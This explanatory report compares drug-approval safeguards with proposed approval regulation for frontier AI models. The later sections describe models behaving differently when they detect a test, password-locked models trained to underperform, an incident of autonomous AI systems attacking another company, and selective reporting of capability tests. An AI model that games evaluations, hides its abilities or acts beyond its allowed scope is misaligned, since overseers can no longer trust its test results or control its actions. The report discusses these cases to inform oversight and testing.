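| Planned, and reported as primary | 11 |
| Planned, but reported as secondary | 4 |
| Planned, but not reported at all | 6 |
| Called primary in the articles | 28 |
| Called primary in the articles, but newly introduced | 12 |

When a gabapentin trial failed on its planned primary outcome, the company either did not report the trial in full or published it with a different primary outcome. Eight articles reported statistically significant results in favour of the drug, and five of those used a primary outcome that differed from the planned one.

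The usual safeguards could not easily have caught this. The company did not seek approval for migraine or bipolar disorder, so the FDA had no marketing application that would have let it compare the results with the protocols. Most of the trials also began before journals required registration, so outsiders had no public record of the planned outcomes. Vedula and colleagues later compared the articles with the same kind of documents and found discrepancies in how the articles described the analyses and the patients included in them.

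Pfizer denied misleading doctors. It objected that the 2009 study grew out of a report written for litigation and that its authors included experts for the plaintiffs (as quoted in ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*). The senior author, Kay Dickersin, had written an expert report for the plaintiffs' lawyers. That is a conflict of interest, but comparing a protocol with an article requires less judgement than deciding whether a drug caused a particular heart attack, and other researchers can repeat the comparison.

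Other trials support gabapentin for some kinds of nerve pain, and the changed outcomes don't prove that it fails for every off-label use. But in 2010 a jury found that Pfizer's marketing had defrauded the insurer Kaiser, and awarded Kaiser $47 million, tripled by law to $142 million. An appeals court upheld the award in 2013.

### Years late and under seal

Lawsuits usually begin after a drug has hurt people, and even then the evidence may stay hidden for years. In 2001 West Virginia sued Purdue Pharma, accusing it of misleading doctors about the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Purdue claimed one dose gave steady relief for 12 hours, but its own records showed the effect often wore off sooner, exposing patients to pain and withdrawal. When doctors complained, sales staff suggested larger doses.

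In 2004 Judge Booker Stephens ruled that a jury could find against Purdue on this evidence. He sealed the evidence without giving reasons, and the state then settled for $10 million. The public learned what the documents contained in 2016, after someone leaked them to the *Los Angeles Times*. About 245,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses in those 12 years. That figure includes deaths from other opioids, some of them illegal, so nobody can say how many lives an earlier release would have saved.

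The secrecy could also keep evidence from the FDA. Philip Thomas, a lawyer suing Purdue for a patient in Mississippi, received more than 250 boxes of records and wanted to show the agency 21 documents. Purdue refused, and in 2010 a judge ruled for the company. Purdue later said it had given the FDA "all or most" of the 21. US regulators of road vehicles and consumer products have advised judges to let lawyers share safety evidence with them. As of 2019 the FDA had not done so, and it told Reuters that it already had the tools to protect patients.

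Reuters reviewed the court records of 115 of the largest product liability cases consolidated before federal judges over 20 years. These cases combined nearly 250,000 individual suits over drugs, cars and other products. Judges had sealed information relevant to public health or safety in 55 of the 115 consolidated cases, according to Claims Journal's *How Plaintiff Lawyers Help Corporate America Keep its Secrets* (2019). They gave no explanation in 85 per cent of those 55 cases.

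The count leaves out state courts and documents that lawyers exchanged but never filed. But reporters had to infer from public descriptions what was under seal, and regulators may already have known some of the sealed information. The figures therefore measure court secrecy more reliably than hidden danger.

Companies have pressed for this secrecy, as Claims Journal's *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019) recounts, but their opponents often accept it. West Virginia agreed to sealing partly to get Purdue's documents without a long fight. A patient's lawyer has a duty to the client, who may prefer a quick payment to a public trial. So the financial motive for searching a company's files can also lead lawyers to keep quiet about what they find.

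### Bendectin and weak claims

Lawsuits can also drive a safe drug off the market. Bendectin, sold in Britain as Debendox, was a widely used treatment for nausea in pregnancy and the drug about which William McBride falsified data. From the late 1970s parents sued its manufacturer, Merrell Dow, claiming that the drug had caused their children's birth defects. The company won most of the trials, but it stopped selling the drug in 1983 because of the cost of defending itself.

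Later studies found no increase in birth defects. Kesselheim and Avorn support drug litigation, but they call Bendectin "probably safe" and the science behind the lawsuits flawed. American women had no approved version of this useful drug for 30 years, until the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients as Diclegis in 2013.

Discovery offers little protection against this kind of mistake. Internal documents can show what a company knew or hid, but determining whether a drug causes birth defects takes studies comparing many pregnancies. In 1993 the Supreme Court ruled in a Bendectin case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, that federal judges must check whether an expert's methods are reliable before a jury hears the testimony. This should stop more of the weakest claims before trial, although a company may still settle to avoid the expense of fighting thousands of them.

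### When federal approval blocks a suit

Injured patients usually sue under state law. Under a principle called preemption, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, so companies often argue that a jury can't hold them liable for using a label the FDA approved. Congress wrote preemption into the statute for medical devices but not for prescription drugs, so judges in drug cases must decide whether a company could have obeyed both the FDA and the state. Five Supreme Court decisions set most of the rules.

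| Case | What the Court decided |
|---|---|
| *Buckman* (2001) | Patients can't sue under state law merely because a company defrauded the FDA to get its product onto the market. |
| *Riegel* (2008) | Full FDA approval of a medical device blocks state claims that would add to or change the federal safety requirements. |
| *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) | FDA approval of a brand-name drug's label does not normally block a claim about missing warnings, because the company can strengthen the label without waiting for permission. |
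| *Mensing* (2011) | Patients can't sue generic manufacturers over inadequate warnings, because a generic must carry the same label as the brand-name drug. |
| *Albrecht* (2019) | A brand-name company can block such a claim if it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for a warning and the agency made clear that it would not approve one, a question for the judge rather than the jury. |

*Buckman* limits lawsuits as a check on company data, because a patient who proves that a company deceived the FDA still needs another legal ground for her claim. *Albrecht* gives companies a reason to be candid, because a company that withholds evidence from the agency can't use the agency's refusal to approve a warning as a defence. *Mensing* affects the most patients, because it covers generics, which fill about nine in ten American prescriptions.

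In January 2006 the FDA declared that its labelling decisions should override nearly all state action on drug safety, including court cases. Kesselheim and Avorn warned that this could free companies from responsibility for failing to study or report risks. In *Levine*, the Supreme Court declined to defer to the FDA's position.

### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

The *Albrecht* case concerned Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax. In 2008 Merck asked to add a warning about fractures of the thigh bone. The FDA refused, then ordered a warning about two years later. After the 2019 decision, a lower court ruled for Merck, but an appeals court reversed the ruling because the FDA's refusal letter was ambiguous, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fosamax Warning Label Dispute Won’t Get Renewed High Court Look* (2025). On 16 June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Merck's appeal, which left 1,046 cases pending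 (Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Won’t Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption* (2025)). The Supreme Court's refusal sets no national precedent, but it left in place the ruling that an unclear FDA rejection is not enough to block a suit.

A year later, in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the manufacturer of the weedkiller Roundup. Seven of the nine justices held on 25 June that federal pesticide law barred a man with cancer from suing over the lack of a cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without one, and Monsanto could not add one without the agency's permission. The Court relied heavily on *Riegel* because the laws on pesticides and medical devices contain nearly identical preemption clauses. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that approving a label doesn't create a federal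 labelling requirement. The Court later sent a $28 million Roundup award back to a lower court, according to Law360's *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell*.

The *Durnell* decision does not directly change the rules for prescription drugs, which contain no such clause and let a brand-name company strengthen a warning on its own. In *Supreme Court Backs Monsanto in Fight Against Roundup Warning Claims*, the law firm FBT Gibbons still expects drug companies to cite the decision in cases where the FDA considered a warning and rejected it. The Court also listed the law on non-prescription drugs among those with similar clauses, but that law expressly preserves product liability suits.

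Litigation over the injectable contraceptive Depo-Provera could have tested how far the FDA's refusal of a warning protects a drug company from lawsuits. Women sued Pfizer over meningioma, a type of brain tumour. Pfizer argued that federal law blocked the claims because the FDA had rejected its proposed tumour warning (Bolado, *Pfizer Says FDA Blocked Tumor Warnings For Depo-Provera*, 2025). The judge put off a decision until the FDA had ruled on a new request from Pfizer (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, *CMO No. 7*, 2025). The agency approved the warning on 12 December 2025, and the judge asked both sides what difference that made (same court, *PTO 30*, 2026). The parties then reached a settlement, dated 22 July 2026, that will offer many of the women a way to resolve their claims (same court, *Case Management Order No. 14*) without a ruling on whether the FDA's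 earlier refusal protected Pfizer.

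## Whether drug-style approval suits AI models

Companies answer the FDA's questions because the agency can refuse to approve their drugs. No American law gives a regulator the same power over artificial intelligence. Since 2023 researchers, politicians and some AI companies have proposed such a law for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three bills that would grant at least part of this power.

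### What approval would require

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. A company must test its product before taking a further step, such as releasing it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step.

Other kinds of regulation leave out the veto, the compulsory tests or both.

| Type of rule | What an AI developer must do | Can the government refuse a release? |
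|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety plans and report serious incidents | No |
| Audit | Let an outside firm check its safety work | Not unless another law says so |
| Liability | Pay for harm after it happens | No |
| Approval | Run required tests and submit the results before release | Yes |

A country can have all four, as the United States does for drugs. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is mainly a disclosure law. The American Action Forum describes a draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would combine disclosure with independent checks but not require government approval before release.

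### Arguments for an approval gate

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and prominent critic of the AI industry, asked Congress in 2023 to create an FDA-like regime for AI. OpenAI publicly supported licensing powerful models that year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

The fullest early case for approval is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023). The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and compared AI models with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices, which includes pacemakers. It concluded that the models were at least as complex as these devices and potentially as dangerous. Because many companies build products on the same few models, a flaw in one model could affect many products. The institute therefore wanted developers to prove a model's safety before selling it, and wanted a second approval for high-risk uses. In 2024 the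 AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, also drew lessons from the FDA. It stressed that developers should have to show that their products work, in addition to showing that they are safe.

Some politicians have taken up the idea. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing at the Department of Energy before the most powerful models could go on sale (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of one of the current bills, wants developers "to show they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

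### Arguments against it

An obvious objection to drug-style approval is that it would delay new models. The leading developers release new models several times a year, so a review as long as the FDA's ten months would often end after the developer had a better model ready. In the meantime, users would go without the new model's benefits, including help with finding and fixing security flaws. A review of a few weeks would delay those benefits much less but give the regulator little time to find anything the developer had missed.

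Approval may also favour large companies, which can more easily afford the tests and the lawyers. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted this and suggested lighter rules for small companies with few users. According to the Office of Rep. Obernolte, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, one of the three bills, tied its stricter duties to research spending for the same reason. This protects start-ups, but a small company could still build a dangerous model if doing so becomes cheap enough.

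The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any government will be tempted to use approval power for political ends. It prefers voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models. Political abuse is a serious risk, but officials have already restricted AI models without an approval law. A statute with written criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal could make abuse harder.

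### An identifiable product

Carpenter and Ezell describe six conditions that make approval workable for drugs, beginning with a product the regulator can identify. A drug is a particular molecule, and the tablets in the pharmacy are chemically the same as those in the pivotal trial. The FDA can therefore pool data from thousands of patients who took the same drug.

An AI model can change soon after release. A customer may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or connect it to software that lets it search the web and run programs. Either change can give the model abilities that the original tests did not measure.

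Lawmakers often decide which models to cover by how much computation their training used. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any substantial later modification (Office of Rep. Trahan (2026)). Tech Policy Press calls such a threshold a screen, not a definition of risk, because inexpensive changes after training can make a model more capable. More efficient methods also weaken the threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a ninth of the threshold.

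Congress could narrow this gap by letting a regulator adjust the threshold and require new tests after important changes. Medical device law offers a partial precedent. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to approve planned changes to a device in advance, so the maker doesn't have to apply again for each one.

The gap is probably permanent for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run or alter a copy. Merck could stop selling Vioxx, but a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the same point about loss of control. A check before release therefore matters more for an open model than for one kept on the developer's computers.

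### Identifiable companies

Every drug application has a sponsor that answers to the FDA, and patents and high costs make it hard for a sponsor to stay anonymous. The leading AI developers are also well known, but another company may turn a developer's model into a product and choose its safeguards without seeing the confidential information needed to test the model properly. Carpenter and Ezell therefore suggest that a regulator might have to approve some decisions by such companies as well as by the original developer.

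A law could name a responsible company for each model and require it to share test results with business customers. That would close most of the gap for commercial products, though not for open models that people modify anonymously.

### Measurable risks

Drug reviewers know many of the harms to look for. If a new painkiller might damage the liver, they can use blood tests to detect the damage and a trial to estimate how often it happens. Catastrophic AI risks have no comparable measures, which Carpenter and Ezell consider perhaps the most important obstacle to drug-style approval of AI models.

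Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get dangerous instructions from a model and never succeed. By the rule of three, the success rate for such attempts could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. That limit would be useful for a drug, because future patients are broadly similar to those in the trial. But hostile users' attempts aren't a random sample, since someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it and share it with others. Even a very low success rate in testing may therefore give little reassurance.

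Testers often use red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests regulators use to see whether financial institutions could survive a crisis. Before the 2008 financial crisis, such tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Red teams have the same weakness, because they mostly test for dangers someone has already imagined. Some models may also behave better in a test than in ordinary use.

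The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. With AI, regulators may not even be able to list all the possible events. Drug regulators sometimes face this problem too, as they did with thalidomide, but they can draw on decades of knowledge about how medicines harm people. Carpenter and Ezell add that a terrible imagined outcome does not by itself justify the strictest rule.

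Congress can fund research and require companies to use the best available tests, but it can't create a valid test by passing a law. Valid tests may come first for specific dangers. For example, evaluators can give a model a realistic computer network and see whether it breaks in, but they have no equally direct test for harms that no one has thought of.

### Visible tests

A drug company can hardly hide a trial from the FDA, but an AI developer can test a model on its own computers without telling anyone. CAISI evaluates models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies before release, but these developers take part voluntarily.

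Regulators can supervise an industry much more closely, as they do with banks. They follow hundreds or even thousands of indicators for each bank every quarter, and Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022. A law could require AI developers to record their safety tests and let officials watch or repeat them. Nothing about the technology prevents this, although a regulator would need enough people who understand the tests.

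### Visible development

A new medicine is hard to sell secretly where insurers, doctors and pharmacists check what they pay for or supply. A large AI training run is also hard to hide, because it needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity. Cloud companies could report such runs to a regulator, and developers could be required to give notice before starting them. These measures would work less well for smaller runs, and hardly at all for data centres in countries that refuse to cooperate.

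An approval law that covered only public release would not be enough, because an AI model can do harm before it goes on sale. A failed drug usually goes unused, but a thief could copy and use an unreleased model, and the developer may use it internally to build its successor. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's AI development, and similar though less alarming evidence from OpenAI.

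### A manageable industry

The FDA oversees many drug companies, but few enough that it can know them, and doctors control access to most of their drugs. Carpenter and Ezell thought high training costs might similarly limit AI to a few dominant developers, but that cheaper methods might allow many more. In late 2026 a few American companies lead the field, but Chinese developers publish advanced open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

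AI also lacks a profession like medicine that decides who may use a powerful product. A law could provide a similar control by restricting the most dangerous abilities to vetted users, such as security researchers. The number of developers is harder to control by law because it depends on how much models cost to train.

### Harms that reach people who never used the model

Unlike a dangerous drug, which mostly hurts the people who take it, an AI model can hurt people who have never used it. For example, a criminal could use one to attack a hospital's computers in another country and harm the patients there. The US government could keep a bad drug from American patients by refusing to approve it, but refusing to approve a model wouldn't protect them from someone running it abroad.

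Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters far more for AI than for drugs. Their history of drug regulation offers some hope, because European countries that once had much weaker approval rules than the United States gradually moved towards the American standard instead of weakening it. However, drug approval took most of a century to reach its present form, and AI developers may not wait that long.

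They suggest that governments can start with lighter rules, such as compulsory reporting, learn from them, and add approval when the tests improve. They admit that the plan's weakness is that the worst harms might be irreversible. An approval law looks workable sooner for a few specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, than for a model's overall safety.

### Restrictions without an approval law

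In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". It lets the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, and help choose those partners (IAPS). Latham & Watkins notes that the government would get access well before public release, and that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes the order as short of formal licensing.

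The administration soon restricted models by other means. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the apparent cause was a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safety restrictions. The government had run no formal test and published no threshold for danger. It therefore used the veto that approval regulation provides, but without the required tests that go with it.

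Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). In July two people told CNBC that officials were deciding who could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), but ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, writes that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. The official may be right that no formal approval exists, but a company that has just seen a rival lose its best products has good reason to comply with even an informal request.

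The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". Conner lists basic questions that remained open in October, including which models the framework covers and whether companies can still share models with foreign governments. By contrast, a drug company can read the FDA's legal standard and much of its guidance before it begins a trial.

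The framework also leaves out open models (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). This is a large gap, since nobody can recall an open model once it has been released.

Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that in October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

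### The three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although a Senate draft from September would have done so, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

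| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Sen. Adam Schiff |
| Latest version | Revised in November | Discussion draft, 2 December | Announced 3 December |
| Who evaluates the models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Yes | Approval required before release |
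| Power to stop a model | Government can block a dangerous model | Commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | No release without approval |

Only the MONITOR Act clearly matches the American drug system since 1962, in which a company must wait for approval before selling a new drug. The SAFE AI Act is closer to the 1938 law, under which a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected, although the Act's safety standards would be stricter. The FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure and outside checks, with a power to intervene in dangerous cases.

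The SAFE AI Act would reach further into development than the other two. Officials would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require people to keep meaningful control of research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, when today's models and tests may be out of date.

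AI companies have published their own proposals. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. OpenAI wants Congress to build on voluntary testing and on state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

A formal approval system would need an act of Congress. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a president who tried to impose one without statutory authority. Even a statute could face a First Amendment challenge, because courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing law anyway. These could include clear criteria, quick decisions and access to a judge. *The Supreme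 Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models.

None of the three bills is law. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

### What Europe requires

The European Union requires developers to test powerful models but lets them release the models without prior approval. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's July threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which several American companies have signed, explains how to meet these duties and calls for a safety report by the time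 of release.

The EU has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. These systems must pass a check against the law's requirements before companies can sell them, but for many systems the company does the check itself.

From August 2026 the AI Act also lets the Commission demand information about a general-purpose model, test the model, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, much as the 1906 law let American officials act against a drug already on sale. For an open model, such an order could stop the developer from distributing more copies, but existing copies would remain in use.

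## Which safeguards carry over to AI capability evidence

AI developers already publish capability evidence, which includes test results and documents showing what a model can or cannot do. They run most of the tests themselves, as drug sponsors do, and outsiders could check the results in many of the same ways without waiting for an approval law. But developers often hope for a different kind of result than drug sponsors need.

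### Why a weak test can help an AI developer

The sponsor of the hypothetical painkiller has to show that the drug relieves pain. If the sponsor enrols too few patients or records their pain carelessly, the trial may miss a real benefit and waste the sponsor's money. A company testing whether its drug works therefore has a good reason to make the test sensitive.

Suppose an AI developer wants to show that its model can't break into a power company's network. It could give the model two attempts at each task instead of 20, or withhold software that a real attacker would use. Either shortcut saves money and makes the model look safer. This can happen without anyone cheating, because staff who get a reassuring result have little reason to keep testing.

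Data on a drug's harms are a closer parallel to AI capability evidence, because a sponsor has no commercial reason to pay for a trial large enough to reveal extra heart attacks.

Companies do not always have an incentive to run weak tests, because customers will pay for some dangerous abilities. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety policy. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, which calls for stronger safeguards. A company that wanted only reassuring results would not have published this one. But skill at finding security flaws is also a selling point, whereas few customers want a model that is good at sabotaging its developer's research.

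A conclusion can also be correct even when the evidence offered for it is poor. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey showed little, partly because the sample was small, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

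### Proving that the test could have found the danger

Drug regulators face the same problem in trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. If the patients in a painkiller trial have little pain to begin with, both drugs will seem to work equally well, even if one is useless. The sponsor therefore has to show that its trial could have detected a difference, a property called assay sensitivity. One way to show this is to add a third group that takes a placebo. If the old painkiller clearly beats the placebo, the trial can distinguish a working drug from a useless one.

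An AI developer could do something similar by giving the same test to a model that is known to have the dangerous ability. If that model also fails, the test is too weak to clear the new one. Evaluators can also hide an ability in a model and see how much work it takes to find it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. Further training on a few good examples often recovered it, but testers may have no such examples for an ability beyond any human expert.

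A drug acts the same way in a trial as in ordinary use, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this ability, called evaluation awareness, among the reasons why testing a finished model just before release is not enough. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, has also worked with OpenAI on experiments in which models' awareness of being tested changed their behaviour (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

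Volkswagen's diesel cars are a better comparison than any drug for an AI model that behaves differently when tested. The cars' software detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust fully only during them. Engineers had programmed the cars to do this, whereas a model might learn such behavior without anyone intending it. Investigators caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road. AI evaluators can likewise study records of real use or make their tests more realistic, but a capable model may notice clues that the testers have missed.

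### Fixing the test plan in advance

Suppose a developer's policy treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. The model solves 52. Staff then recheck the 52 successes and find four in which the model came across the answer in a file left on the test computer by mistake. They remove those four, and the developer announces a score of 48, below the threshold.

All four corrections may be right, but nobody has rechecked the 48 failures. If the model failed four of those tasks only because the test computer ran out of memory, a review of all 100 tasks would have produced a score of 52 again. ChemoCentryx did the opposite in the Tavneos trial, rechecking failures because it needed more successes.

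A score of 48 would be weak evidence of safety even without the selective recheck. A model that can solve half of all such tasks would score 48 or lower on about 38 per cent of tests, by luck in which tasks came up. To rule out a true rate of 50 per cent at the 0.025 limit used in pivotal drug trials, the developer would need a score of 39 or lower.

A useful analysis plan would state the number of tasks, the tools and attempts allowed, the score needed to clear the model, and what the company will do if the model misses that score. It would also require anyone who revisits the grading to review both failures and successes. Developers publish thresholds, but the wording often leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI's "Critical" level, for example, covers a model that can attack "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. No American law requires developers to file a full analysis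 plan before testing.

The invented score of 52 has a real counterpart. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the confidential version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

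The choice of analysis can greatly change an estimate of AI progress. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but the benchmark figure behind this ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). An honest company could have picked a method that gave a figure above or below two. Tests of how a model behaves in simulated dilemmas leave even more choices open. Anthropic has written that designing them involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom", according to VentureBeat.

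An AI developer can get around an advance plan more easily than a drug sponsor can. A sponsor can't see the results of a pivotal trial before it treats the patients, but a developer can run a test, write the plan after seeing the results, and then run the test officially. An outside evaluator could prevent this by keeping the tasks secret until the developer has handed over both the plan and the model.

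### A register of every run

Because testing a model is cheap, a developer can also repeat a test until it gets a result it likes. Suppose a model solves 52 per cent of hacking tasks in the long run. On a single test of 100 tasks, it would score below 50 about 31 per cent of the time. If the developer runs five tests, each with fresh tasks, the chance that at least one score falls below 50 is about 84 per cent. A reader who sees only the lowest score can't tell how many tests the developer ran.

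The best evidence that AI companies publish results selectively comes from tests in which they wanted high scores. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the site let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score among them would on average exceed their true level by about two standard errors. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a model, and their scores differed by 17 points.

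The site's operators replied that any developer could submit models for testing, and that it is not unfair to a company if a rival chooses to test more often. They have a point about fairness between companies, but readers still need to know how many versions a company tried. On a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer would keep the lowest score instead of the highest.

A register could solve this by recording each test run before it starts, along with the model version and the threshold the test bears on. No regulator keeps one for AI. Computer logs would make a register easier to build, because an auditor could compare it with the company's records of what it ran and for how long, and ask about any large gap. But developers test models automatically throughout training, which would make registration harder than it is for drug trials. The important runs would be hard to find in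 a list of several hundred thousand. Limiting the register to tests for a few named dangers would keep it readable, but a company could then describe an unwelcome result as an informal experiment or say it came from a different version of the model.

### Transcripts as participant-level data

A transcript is the full record of one attempt at a task, with the instructions, the model's reasoning and actions, and what the software returned. Like participant-level data from a trial, transcripts let outsiders check results case by case. With the transcripts of the 100 hacking tasks, an outsider could find the four undeserved successes and the four failures caused by the memory problem.

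Transcripts have some advantages over patient records. Software records them automatically, so nobody has to copy data onto a form, and they contain no patient's private information. An outsider who also has the model can repeat a test in days, while repeating a drug trial takes years and hundreds of new patients. But the outsider would also need the same surrounding software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a point made by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that better software around a weaker model can let it outperform a stronger one.

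Developers have reason to keep transcripts private, since some could teach a reader how to carry out an attack, and a rival could train its own model on the reasoning. So far, a few trusted evaluators have seen them under contract. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR has also received confidential documents, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

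This safeguard fails if the developer chooses which transcripts to hand over. A random sample, drawn by the evaluator from a complete register, would be much harder to manipulate. Evaluators also have too many transcripts to read, so they often use AI to search them and may miss what the AI misses. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what led it to act.

### Assessors inside the companies

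FDA inspectors usually arrive after a trial has ended, but some AI companies now let outside assessors work in their offices during model training and testing. Apollo argues that this is necessary because a model can do harm inside the company long before its release. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, which happened too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch the problem.

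In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive promised to bring in outside assessors, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised them "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work on those terms. The six METR employees use company equipment and have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes. METR can publish its findings. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

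For its first results from inside Anthropic, METR spent 11 weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about 15 people. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, especially for anyone who worries about the pace of AI. METR could still give its main conclusions and say where redactions affected them, but readers have to trust its judgement, much as they have to trust the FDA on data it keeps secret.

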